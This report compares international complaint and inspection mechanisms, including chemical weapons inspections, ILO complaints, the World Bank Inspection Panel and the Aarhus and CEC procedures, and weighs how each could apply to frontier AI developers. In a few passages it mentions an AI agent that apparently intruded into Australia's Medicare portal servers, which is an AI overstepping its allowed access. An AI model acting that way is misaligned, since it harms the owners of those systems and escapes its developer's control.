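The long wait for access inside the site leaves time to resolve any dispute over its boundary. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the boundary that the inspected state proposed applies, but it must enclose the whole area that the requesting state named. Under an arrangement called managed access, the inspected state may cover equipment and take other steps inside the site to protect unrelated secrets.

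These limits suit a chemical plant, where traces are hard to remove in four or five days, but would not suit a data centre. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site but not people leaving on foot, so an employee could carry out a drive full of logs. An employee could also delete the logs from another country. An AI developer's records would need to be frozen, or copied to somewhere outside its control, from the moment it learned of the request.

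After the inspection, the Executive Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the requesting state abused its right. If it finds abuse, it can consider whether that state should pay some of the inspection's cost. Paying would be a light penalty for a government, so any real deterrent is probably the embarrassment of a public finding against it.

### Why no state has requested one

In May 2002, five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through an imaginary challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) lists three considerations that would affect any decision to request a real one: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused state would retaliate with a request of its own. Accusations from the time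 illustrate the third. The United States accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

The imaginary case began with an American paediatrician working for a humanitarian group abroad. A worker at a chemical plant told her that the plant was making poison gas, and she reported this to the State Department when she got home. Intercepted phone calls and infrared images supported the story, so the US government requested an inspection, which the paediatrician could not have requested herself. In a real case, the government would have had to decide how much of its other evidence it could reveal without showing how that evidence was collected.

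In the scenario, the OPCW also wanted to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew there could each take only ten passengers per flight that week. It had almost no money set aside for challenge inspections, so it would have had to cut routine ones. The treaty's strict deadlines are of limited use if the organisation cannot afford to keep a team ready.

An inspection might also fail to settle the matter. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled chemical weapons but might find a pattern of discrepancies. The accusing state would then have used up political goodwill, and perhaps exposed a source, to get an ambiguous report. A state that had hidden its weapons well could cite that report as proof of its innocence. The longer states have gone without a challenge inspection, the more politically charged the first one would be.

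Syria seemed the most likely target for a first challenge inspection request. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered one after an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 that killed about 43 people. But the OPCW already had a fact-finding mission for Syria, and in 2018 its members set up a team to identify those responsible for attacks. In April 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators blamed it for several attacks. States could therefore get findings and impose a penalty without a challenge inspection. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, still urged states to establish a precedent for one.

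It is hard to know whether the unused right to send inspectors at short notice has deterred states from building secret plants. States may equally have concluded that no rival would dare to use it. A right of referral for frontier AI would also risk going unused if only governments could use it, since most governments want good relations with the United States and China.

### The UN Secretary-General's investigations

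States can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate such allegations when any member state reports them, according to the UN disarmament office's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*. The Security Council endorsed this the following year. The Secretary-General does not need a Council vote to begin, so permanent members cannot veto an investigation. This is especially useful for biological weapons, because the treaty that bans them has no inspectors and directs complaints to the Security Council.

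However, the Secretary-General cannot send a team into a country without its government's consent. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists investigations under the current guidelines in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013.

The Syrian investigation began in March 2013 with a request from Syria's own government, which said that rebels had used chemical weapons at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Britain and France asked for an investigation of other alleged attacks. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon agreed within days to investigate, but Syria did not want the team to look beyond Khan al-Assal. The inspectors did not reach Damascus until 18 August.

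Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of the city. The United States, Britain and France signed a letter dated the same day asking for an urgent investigation, but Russia and China did not, according to Global Issues' *U.S., UK, France Seek Wider U.N. Support for Syria Probe* (2013). The team, which was a short drive away, began work in the area on 26 August. On 16 September, the United Nations' *Report on the Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons in the Ghouta Area* (2013) concluded that chemical weapons had been used there on a relatively large scale.

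The team did not say who carried out the attack because its mandate did not allow it to, as IPS's *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) explained. The government and the rebels kept blaming each other. Even so, the attack and the threat of American air strikes led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention that September and give up the weapons it declared.

The General Assembly could create a similar power for serious AI incidents by a majority vote. Consent would be less of an obstacle than it was in Syria, at least at first, because an AI agent can leave traces in a country far from its developer. Australia could have admitted a UN team to the Medicare portal's servers without asking the United States. The team would still have needed cooperation from the United States or OpenAI to see OpenAI's logs. Any UN team would also need authority to say whose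 model was responsible, because a victim may not know, as Hugging Face did not at first.

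## How do complaint systems open to unions, citizens and campaign groups work?

Only a government can demand a chemical weapons inspection, but unions, residents and campaign groups can take some other complaints directly to an international body. They have done so for more than 20 years at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Bank, and the environmental commission of Canada, Mexico and the United States, and under the Aarhus Convention on environmental rights. None of these bodies can order a company to do anything, so a complaint about a company's conduct has to be directed at the government that regulates it or the lender that finances it.

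| Question | ILO | World Bank Inspection Panel | Aarhus committee | North American commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Unions, employers' organisations, conference delegates and states | Two or more people whom a project harms or may harm | Any member of the public | Citizens and organisations of the three countries |
| About whom? | Member states | The World Bank | Member states and the EU | The three governments |
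| On what grounds? | Breach of a labour treaty | Harm from a breach of the Bank's own policies | Breach of rights to environmental information, participation and access to courts | Failure to enforce an environmental law |
| Must the body respond? | Yes, but it can decline to open a full inquiry | Yes, but the Bank's Board must approve an investigation | Yes, with reasoned findings if the complaint is admissible | Yes, but the governments decide whether it prepares a full report |
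| What can follow? | Recommendations and, in extreme cases, collective pressure | Findings and an action plan | Recommendations, a caution or loss of treaty privileges | A published record of the facts, without a verdict |

### The International Labour Organization

The ILO is a UN agency whose 187 member states negotiate labour treaties, known as conventions. Unions and employers' organisations hold half the seats on its Governing Body, so union representatives help decide what happens to complaints that other unions have filed.

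A union's simplest option is to file a representation under Article 24 of the ILO's constitution, alleging that a government has failed to observe a convention it has ratified. The Governing Body appoints a committee of three, with one member each from governments, employers and unions, and asks the government to respond. If the response is unsatisfactory, the Governing Body may publish it with the representation, according to *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms* by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups. FIDH warns in *Representations regarding violations of ILO conventions* that the procedure can last several years without interim results that campaigners could use.

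A complaint under Article 26 can lead to a more serious investigation. Another state that has ratified the convention can file one, as can any delegate to the ILO's annual conference, including union delegates. The Governing Body may then appoint a commission of inquiry, though it normally does so only for persistent and serious violations. The commission usually consists of three independent people, who hear witnesses and try to visit the country. FIDH's *Complaints Under Article 26 Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions* counts about 35 complaints and 14 commissions.

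After a commission reports, the government has three months to accept its recommendations or take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. No government has taken a dispute to the Court. If a government fails to carry out the recommendations, the Governing Body can propose measures to the annual conference under Article 33.

Unions can also complain to the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association about violations of the right to organise, even if the state has not ratified the relevant conventions. This committee is much busier, and its case numbers have passed 3,000. Some cases stay open for years. In June 2025 the committee issued only an interim report on two Colombian cases that were more than ten years old.

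### Qatar's agreement and Belarus's refusal

Qatar relied on migrants for more than 90% of its workforce as it prepared to host the 2022 football World Cup. Most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. In 2013, two international union federations filed a representation with the ILO about forced labour. In June 2014, union delegates at the ILO conference filed an Article 26 complaint.

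The Governing Body sent a mission to Qatar, asked for progress reports and repeatedly postponed its decision on whether to appoint a commission of inquiry, which gave Qatar a reason to negotiate. In November 2017 Qatar agreed to a three-year reform programme with the ILO, and the Governing Body closed the complaint without appointing a commission. By 2020 Qatar had abolished the permission requirements for nearly all workers, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage that also covered migrants.

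Pressure on Belarus has achieved much less. In 2004 a commission of inquiry found that the government had interfered with independent unions. In 2007 the EU withdrew trade preferences from Belarus over the violations, but the government carried out few of the commission's recommendations. Scoop's *Belarus* reports that by March 2023 the government had imprisoned several union leaders and closed unions. The Governing Body then froze the ILO's dealings with Belarus, except for efforts to secure compliance, and proposed a resolution under Article 33. The conference adopted it that June, 19 years after the commission reported.

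The resolution asks governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Belarus, but lets them decide what to do. In November 2025 the Governing Body noted the release of two union leaders, Aliaksandr Yarashuk and Henadz Fiadynich, according to Charter97 (2025), a Belarusian news site. They were among 52 prisoners whose release the United States had negotiated, so the ILO's pressure was at most one cause. In March 2026 Yarashuk told the Governing Body that Belarus was still holding 20 members of independent unions. Members voted 40 to 2, with 8 abstentions, to demand that Belarus cooperate with the ILO's special envoy, whom it refuses to recognise, according to Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate*.

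The conference has used Article 33 only three times, according to *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* by ITUC-AP, the Asia-Pacific branch of an international union federation. Two of the three concerned Myanmar. After the first, in 2000, the military government gradually let ILO staff work in the country and take complaints of forced labour. The conference lifted the last measures in 2013, after Myanmar had begun political reforms.

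The army seized power again in 2021, and the ILO's conference adopted its second resolution on Myanmar in June 2025. The Star's *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated* (2025) reported that the military called the resolution "politically motivated". The military has since released some labour activists, but the European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) describes the military's failure to comply with the ILO's recommendations as deliberate.

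### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and dams. Its Board of Executive Directors, which represents member governments, created the Inspection Panel in 1993 after protests over a dam in India that would displace more than 100,000 people.

The Panel has three members who are independent of the Bank's management. It had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries by May 2026, according to The Conversation's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026). The complainants must live in the area the project affects, or appoint someone to represent them, and must have raised the problem with Bank staff first. A complaint then goes through five steps:

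1. The Panel registers it, and the Bank's management responds.
2. The Panel checks whether the complaint is eligible and recommends whether to investigate.
3. The Board decides whether to approve an investigation. If it does, the complainants and the borrowing government can try mediation first.
4. The Panel investigates whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether this caused harm.
5. Management proposes an action plan, and the Board decides whether to approve it.

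In the 1990s the third step was a serious obstacle. Directors from borrowing countries often saw an investigation of the Bank as an investigation of their governments. Before the Board voted, management and borrowers also presented plans to fix the problems, which gave directors a reason to refuse an investigation. In 1997 the Board limited an investigation of a power project at Singrauli, India, to a study of documents at the Bank's Washington headquarters.

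According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's operating procedures, the Bank's Board reviewed the rules in 1996 and 1999. The second review largely settled the problem because the directors agreed to approve, without debating the merits, any investigation the Panel recommended. They could still question whether a complaint met the technical conditions, and they kept control of the Panel's appointments and budget, and of what happens after it reports.

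A complaint from western Uganda had an unusually large effect. In December 2014 residents reported that workers on a Bank-funded road project had sexually abused girls, among other harms. The Bank cancelled its funding a year later but still paid for programmes to protect and support children in the area. In 2016 the Panel found that Bank staff had not assessed or supervised the project properly.

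The World Bank's Inspection Panel judges the Bank by the Bank's own written policies, and it can act on harm that has not yet happened. A similar panel could judge a frontier AI developer by its own published promises, such as OpenAI's reported deadlines for disclosing incidents. But the Bank's Board can order staff to open their files to the Panel, while a developer would have to agree to open its files or be required to by law.

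### The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee

The 1998 Aarhus Convention gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. Its nearly 50 members are mostly European countries, plus the EU. The United States and China have not joined.

Any person or organisation can complain to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, which has nine independent experts, even if they have not suffered harm. In 2026, for example, an individual complained about the approval of an electricity substation on the Scottish island of Lewis. The proposal had drawn 860 objections, but councillors heard from only two objectors, according to Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges*. The complaint was number 230 in the committee's register, which includes complaints not yet accepted.

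If the committee finds a complaint admissible, the government has up to five months to reply. The committee usually holds a hearing, sends its draft findings to both sides for comment and then publishes a final version. It takes into account whether the complainant could have used the national courts, but it can proceed if those courts are too slow or cannot provide an adequate remedy. The convention's members meet every four years and decide whether to endorse the findings, so far almost always by consensus.

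In 2008 ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained that environmental groups had almost no way to challenge decisions by EU institutions. The committee gave its first findings in 2011 and completed them in March 2017. The convention's members then postponed their decision on the findings until 2021 at the EU's request. In October 2021, almost 13 years after the complaint, the EU changed its rules so that campaign groups could ask its institutions to review many more of their decisions, and could go to the EU's courts if they were dissatisfied with the answer.

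The convention already applies to data centres, which are one part of the AI industry. Martins (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, complains that authorities routinely refuse to tell the public about the environmental effects of data centres, citing security or competition. A resident who was refused figures on a data centre's water use could complain to the committee once other remedies had failed. The convention does not let residents ask whether the models running there are safe.

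### North American citizen submissions

Canada, Mexico and the United States set up the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC) in 1994 as part of their free trade arrangements. Its governing Council consists of the three countries' environment ministers or their representatives. A citizen or organisation from any of the three countries can file a submission asserting that one of the governments is failing to enforce its environmental law effectively.

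The CEC's secretariat first checks whether the submission meets the formal conditions and deserves a response from the government. If the response leaves important questions open, the secretariat can recommend a factual record (a detailed public report on the matter) and must give the Council its reasons, as the CEC's *Tijuana Wastewater Management* explains. It prepares the record only if at least two of the three governments instruct it to, so the accused government can block a record only with the support of one of the others.

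By 28 November 2025, the secretariat had received 116 submissions and the process had led to 29 factual records, according to Solano's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters*. Mexico was the subject of 66 submissions and 18 records. The United States was the subject of 14 submissions on its own and only two records, although a third, on the protection of right whales, was due that December. The secretariat also rejects some submissions. In September 2026, it closed one on vehicle emissions in Mexico after a revised version again failed to meet the conditions, according to the CEC's *Vehicle Emissions Control* (2026).

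Many submissions concern a single company. One filed in November 2026 is about pollution from refineries run by Pemex, Mexico's state oil company (CEC, 2026). An earlier case, about the Metales y Derivados lead smelter in Tijuana, shows what a factual record can achieve. Mexican authorities closed the smelter in 1994, and its owner moved to California, leaving thousands of tonnes of toxic waste near people's homes. In 1998, a San Diego campaign group and local residents filed a submission arguing that Mexico had failed to enforce its hazardous waste laws.

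The CEC published its factual record in 2002, describing the contamination and the danger to health. Like all factual records, it contained no ruling on whether the government had broken its obligations. Campaigners used it to keep up the pressure, and in 2004 Mexico agreed to clean up the site. The work was finished around the end of 2008.

### Complaining that a host state fails to supervise a developer

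Of these models, citizen submissions most closely resemble a complaint that a host state has failed to supervise an AI developer. The complainant can describe what a company did, and only has to compare the government's actions with the government's own legislation. They don't have to show that the government directed the company or broke a general duty under international law. Under a similar agreement on AI, an Australian campaign group could have complained about American supervision of OpenAI after the Medicare portal incident, even if the Australian government did not want a dispute with an ally.

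The complaint about sewage in Tijuana is a useful parallel because the harm also crosses a border. San Diego Coastkeeper, an American group, filed it in January 2026. According to CEC's *Tijuana Wastewater Management* (2026), the group asserts that Mexico is failing to enforce its laws on wastewater and on notifying the United States through the two countries' shared channels. Late notice was also one of Australia's main complaints about OpenAI. In November, less than ten months after the submission, the secretariat recommended a factual record.

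This kind of complaint works only if the host state has a suitable law. American law prohibits intentional unauthorised access to computers, but OpenAI said the intrusion was unintended, and Congress had passed none of the bills to regulate AI companies. This kind of complaint would suit the EU better, because an outsider could claim that the European Commission was failing to enforce the AI Act's duty to assess a model's risks.

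The agreement would also need to provide access to evidence. The CEC's secretariat can use public information, material from governments and complainants, and work by its own experts, but it cannot compel a company to hand over records. A factual record about the supervision of OpenAI would therefore depend largely on what OpenAI and the US government chose to release, whereas one about a polluted river can draw on samples that anyone can take.

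### What happened after the complaints

The best evidence on how often governments comply comes from the Aarhus system. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020) compared the committee's recommendations in its access-to-justice rulings from 2004 to 2012 with the progress that the convention's members later recorded. Governments had complied to some degree in fewer than 41% of cases and had made no progress in 59%.

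These figures mostly measure changes in the law, not in how officials and courts behave. When the committee reviewed Germany's progress, for example, it accepted new legislation without asking for evidence of how courts applied it. The study could also miss successes that took longer, since it was published a year before the EU changed its rules in response to ClientEarth's complaint.

According to the study, governments' decisions to comply usually depended on what a ruling asked for and how well that fitted domestic circumstances, and much less on whether the ruling was binding. If the same is true of AI, a complaint body without binding powers could still have some influence, but it would struggle to persuade a host state that opposed regulation in principle. The sample consists of the EU and countries in Europe and Central Asia, so it is a weak guide to how the United States or China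 would respond.

Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, is more positive, crediting the committee's findings with legal reforms in the EU, Germany, the Czech Republic and Britain, where they helped limit the cost of going to court over the environment. Bechtel works for ClientEarth and has an interest in the committee's success, but his examples are specific enough to check. They also show that a complaint can benefit people who had no part in it. After the EU's reform, for example, any qualifying environmental group could ask for a review.

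Complainants have benefited less consistently. The Inspection Panel had investigated 36 of 128 complaints (28%) by its 25th anniversary, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. Some of the others succeeded without an investigation because the Bank resolved the problem first. The neighbours of the Tijuana smelter waited a decade after complaining to get their clean-up.

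Qatar is one of the few cases with figures on what happened after the law changed. The ILO reported in 2022 that basic pay had risen to the new minimum for about 280,000 workers, 13% of the workforce. Human rights groups continued to find unpaid wages and workers who had paid illegal recruitment fees. Attention from the World Cup also put pressure on Qatar, so the reforms were not due to the complaint alone. But the complaint gave the ILO a way to use that attention to secure an agreed programme and an office in the country.

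The Ugandan complaint changed how the World Bank runs other projects. The Bank set up a task force on sexual violence and wrote new guidance for its staff. Since 2021 it has been able to bar contractors from its projects for two years if they fail to meet their obligations to prevent sexual abuse. The Bank could do this quickly because it controls the projects' funding. A body that could only report on an AI developer would need a government or a major customer to impose a similar penalty.

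Sometimes the report comes too late to make much difference. Four American groups complained to the CEC in 2021 that Mexico was not protecting the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in fishing nets. The secretariat published its factual record in August 2025, when fewer than ten vaquitas remained, according to Solano.

### Delay and control by governments

In March 2025 the Aarhus committee was completing cases filed between 2015 and 2017, according to Bechtel. Its members are unpaid, and two full-time staff supported them at the time.

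More money would help, but the Aarhus Convention depends on voluntary contributions. In November 2025 its members declined to change this, and only about $20,000 was available for 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025). The secretariat warned that it might have to drop some work, starting with a procedure that protects environmental defenders. By mid-2026 staff were losing their contracts and more than half of the members had not yet paid that year's contributions, according to the EEB, a network of environmental groups.

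Martins accuses governments of deliberately underfunding the system because they dislike its findings. The figures show a shortage but not the motive for it, and the UN's wider cash crisis is also a cause. But governments do have the incentive she describes, because they fund the committee that investigates them, and a slower committee causes them less trouble.

Governments have also criticised the process. In October 2025 the committee published findings in a 2017 case about Britain's public consultation on its EU withdrawal bill. The EU argued that findings issued so close to the November meeting of the convention's members were too long and complex for governments to assess in time. The members postponed their decision on Britain and agreed to review the complaint procedure. Governments can fairly ask for more than a month to read a ruling, but the committee's critics would be more convincing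 if they also funded the staff needed to produce rulings faster. According to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, Britain had indicated before the meeting that it would refuse to endorse the committee's findings, so more time might not have changed its position.

At the North American commission (CEC), governments can delay a case by not voting. Solano's list shows that in November 2025 the Council had yet to act on seven of the secretariat's recommendations for factual records. The oldest, about a railway through the forests of southern Mexico, dated from April 2023. Even so, the CEC received its eighth submission of 2026 in July, already a record for a calendar year, and at least four more by mid-November. This increase does not show that the process works, since people may use it because they have nowhere else to go.

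Since 2016, the World Bank has tried to improve follow-up by having management report twice a year on its action plans. The Inspection Panel publishes these reports, including *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). This makes it harder for the Bank to forget its commitments, but management itself reports on whether it has kept them.

The Bank is considering whether to merge the Panel with two other complaint offices, one of which handles loans to private companies. Danny Bradlow and David Hunter, law professors who helped to establish the Panel, accept in The Conversation that a merger is feasible but fear that a badly planned one would make the system less independent. They want separate offices for investigations and mediation, with three people leading investigations because a single head would find it harder to resist pressure from management.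 They also point out that no merger would stop a lender from ignoring findings. The office for private-sector loans once found that the Bank's private lending arm had broken its own rules over a coal-fired power plant in India, and the lender ignored the finding.

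## How have rights of referral been abused, and why do some go unused?

Governments have given inspectors forged papers, made accusations for propaganda, and used an international police network to pursue exiles. Some have asked a court to investigate their own wars, and the court then prosecuted only their enemies. Other governments have not used their rights of referral for decades, even when they had good reason to complain.

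A complaint is an abuse if the complainant knows it is false or makes it for a purpose the procedure was not meant to serve. A complaint can fail without being an abuse, because the complainant may be honestly mistaken, or right but unable to prove it. Motives are hard to prove, so people still disagree about whether several of the best-known cases were abuses.

### Forged papers about uranium from Niger

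In early 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, the IAEA was examining claims that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad. It asked the United States for information and in February received documents suggesting that Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons. According to a declassified CIA note, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the United States had got the documents from another government and warned the IAEA that they might not be genuine.

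VOA reported that the IAEA compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government. The forgeries were crude. Sources told CNN (2003) that the signature of Niger's president looked "childlike", and that a letter dated October 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them unfounded, according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. The CIA did not dispute this in its note, written four days later.

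No one has publicly established who forged the papers, and the American officials who handed them over may not have known they were false. A government can therefore pass on false evidence that it did not make, which makes blame hard to assign. The agency exposed the forgery within weeks because it had genuine letters to compare the papers with. The invasion still began 13 days after ElBaradei spoke.

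### Two accusations of biological warfare

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. Under Article V, members must consult each other about problems, and any member can ask for a formal meeting of all members. Under Article VI, a member can submit a complaint, with evidence, to the Security Council if it believes another member has broken the convention. Cuba used Article V against the United States in 1997. Russia used both articles in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine.

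Cuba's complaint followed a flight on 21 October 1996, when an American anti-narcotics plane, of a kind used for spraying, crossed the country with permission on its way to Grand Cayman, according to The Trench's *CBRNe Treaties are like roses* (2022). Cuba then found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, and linked it to the flight. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner below, according to Cuba's statement of the facts in The Militant. An American spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the plane had no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel. An entomologist told the newspaper that the insect was widespread in the region.

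Members met in Geneva for three days that August. The chairman, the British diplomat Ian Soutar, said that the flight and the infestation had both clearly happened but that the meeting could not establish a causal link, according to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The BWC States Parties' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some members thought questions remained, while others thought the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. Soutar invited further technical comments and reported in December that a definite conclusion had not been possible.

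Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, describes the evidence that Russia presented to a formal meeting in September 2022:

- an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare;
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that Russia said had little to do with local diseases;
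- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- American funding for Ukraine under a programme to reduce biological threats.

The United States and Ukraine rejected the claims, and 42 other states agreed with the two countries. Eight, including China, supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought its questions deserved answers, but Lentzos found that no state except Russia alleged a breach. Another 25 states attended without recording a view, and more than half of the convention's members stayed away.

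In October Russia took its complaint to the Security Council. It submitted 310 pages and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate, Lederer (2022) reported. The investigation would have been the Council's first under the convention, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). On 2 November only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, according to The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry*. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

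After the vote, Russia's deputy ambassador said Western countries had shown that "the law does not apply to them", and the American ambassador accused Russia of disinformation and bad faith, Kyiv Post reported. Norway abstained. Its deputy ambassador said Russia's documents consisted mainly of assertions and interpretations, but that Norway did not want to set a bad precedent for future requests made in good faith (Heimerback, 2022, *SC*). A dubious complaint can thus put honest members in a difficult position, because voting it down may make later good-faith complaints harder to bring.

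There is a strong case that Russia's complaint was propaganda. Russia stepped up its accusations as it invaded Ukraine, and raised them at the Security Council three times before it requested the formal meeting. Still, it followed the procedure, and members published more than 70 working papers at the September meeting, which made it easy to see how weak the evidence was and how few states accepted it. Cuba had a specific event to explain and may have been sincere, although it was also a long-standing opponent of the United States. Neither complaint led to an inspection that might have settled the matter, so Cuba and Russia could go on repeating their accusations.

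### Interpol notices against exiles

Notices from Interpol, the international police organisation, show what can happen when governments make thousands of requests a year against named people, although Interpol does not judge complaints. Any of its 196 members can ask it to publish a Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to find someone and provisionally arrest them for extradition. A member can also send a similar request, called a diffusion, directly to other countries' police.

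Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids it from political, military, religious or racial activities. A task force checks each Red Notice before publication, including whether the person is a refugee or a political activist, according to Interpol's *Compliance and review*. Police receive diffusions by email before this check is finished, with a warning that Interpol has not yet approved them.

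Interpol sometimes acts on political requests. In July 2021 Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, at Casablanca airport because of a Red Notice that China had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but it cannot make a government release anyone. Hasan spent 43 months in jail, according to *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026).

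In 2024 Interpol issued 15,548 Red Notices, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. It also rejected 2,462 notices and diffusions, 194 of them for breaking the neutrality rule and another 111 over human rights concerns. The remaining 88% failed on other grounds. The political abuse that Interpol detects therefore accounts for a small share of its rejections, though these figures don't measure how much abuse it misses.

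People who believe Interpol holds improper data about them can apply to an independent body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025) reports that the commission received a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024. The commission found a breach of Interpol's rules in about 60% of the cases where someone had asked for data to be deleted.

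The 60% figure cannot be extended to all notices, because only people with a complaint apply to the commission, and it decides some cases against a government because its police never answered. In the harder cases that the commission discussed in full session, it found that 65% of the data complied with the rules. The commission has also received false documents, and it suspects misconduct by applicants, their representatives and police officials.

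The commission is also slow. It should decide on deletion requests within nine months, but McHenry acknowledged a very large backlog and expected delays to worsen in 2025. Igor Pestrikov, a Russian businessman who had fled to France, waited seven months for the commission to remove a Russian request against him. He could not travel abroad for almost two years, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*, an investigation with the BBC based on leaked files.

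Stricter checks can push abuse into other channels. Interpol began reviewing all Russian notices and diffusions more closely in March 2022. It blocked 14 in the first four months of 2024, including seven against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin. But Disclose found that Russian police also used Interpol's messaging system to ask other countries about exiles, and that Turkey supplied details about two of Putin's opponents.

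Interpol's members exchange tens of millions of these messages a year, compared with 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions in 2025, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026). In 2024 the members changed the rules so that Interpol's staff cannot read a message between two countries unless they have permission or learn of a possible breach. A government that fails to get a Red Notice can therefore send much the same request privately. Charlie Magri, one of the article's two writers, represents people who challenge notices, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but the leaked messages support his concern.

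Interpol told Tatlow that it reviews requests carefully and that notices regularly help to catch murderers and other criminals. Because of its data rules, it does not publish figures for each country. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a government makes many improper requests or simply many requests.

### Governments that refer their own wars

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A member state can refer a situation, such as a war, to the court's prosecutor. The first referrals came from governments that wanted the court to investigate wars on their own territory, although the states that drafted its treaty had mostly expected governments to refer crimes in other countries.

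In December 2003 Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, referred "the situation concerning the Lord's Resistance Army" to the International Criminal Court. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) was a rebel group that had killed thousands of civilians and abducted children. The referral's wording left out crimes by Uganda's own army. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, replied that he would consider crimes by all sides in northern Uganda, but then announced the referral at a press conference with Museveni. In 2005 the court issued warrants for five LRA commanders. It charged no one from the army, although human rights groups had accused soldiers of murder, rape and torture.

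Moreno-Ocampo argued that the LRA's crimes were far more serious, and the LRA had killed far more people. His critics replied that he depended on the government for access and security and so had reason not to offend it. Museveni also treated the case as something he could bargain with. In 2006 he offered the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, an amnesty if peace talks succeeded, but the court kept its warrants in force.

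President Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of the Congo made a similar referral in 2004. It covered crimes anywhere in the country, so its wording was not selective, but the trials that followed were all of militia leaders. The court struggled to get evidence against powerful people in Kabila's government or in neighbouring states, which had armed some of the militias.

These referrals also gave a new court its first cases. The ICC has no police force and needs governments to arrest suspects and protect investigators. Congo was already holding Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader, and sent him to The Hague in 2006. In 2012 he became the first person the court convicted, for using child soldiers. The Security Council referred the war in Darfur in 2005 against Sudan's wishes, and Sudan's government later refused to hand over its president, Omar al-Bashir.

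The prosecutor had also encouraged the referrals. In 2003 he said he was ready to investigate in Congo on his own initiative but would welcome a referral, so it is unfair to blame only Museveni and Kabila for the selective results. The court refused to let Uganda narrow its case, but a case can still end up narrow when the court gets most of its help from the government that tried to narrow it.

### Rights that states leave unused

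The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination took effect in 1969. Any member state may complain about another to a committee of experts without that state's consent. If the two cannot settle the matter, a five-person commission tries to help them reach an agreement and can make recommendations. Several later human rights treaties have similar procedures, most of which apply only to states that have accepted them. No state used any of these procedures until 2018.

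That March, Qatar filed complaints against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had cut ties with it in 2017 and ordered Qatari citizens to leave. In April, Palestine complained about Israel's treatment of Palestinians in the occupied territory. The committee agreed to hear all three cases. Qatar suspended its complaints in 2021, after the Gulf states restored relations. A commission completed its report on the Palestinian complaint in 2024 without Israel's cooperation.

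These cases support the explanation that states avoid complaining because it harms relations. Qatar and Palestine had few good relations left to protect, and Qatar stopped once its relations had improved. Cuba and Russia already had very bad relations with the United States when they complained under the Biological Weapons Convention.

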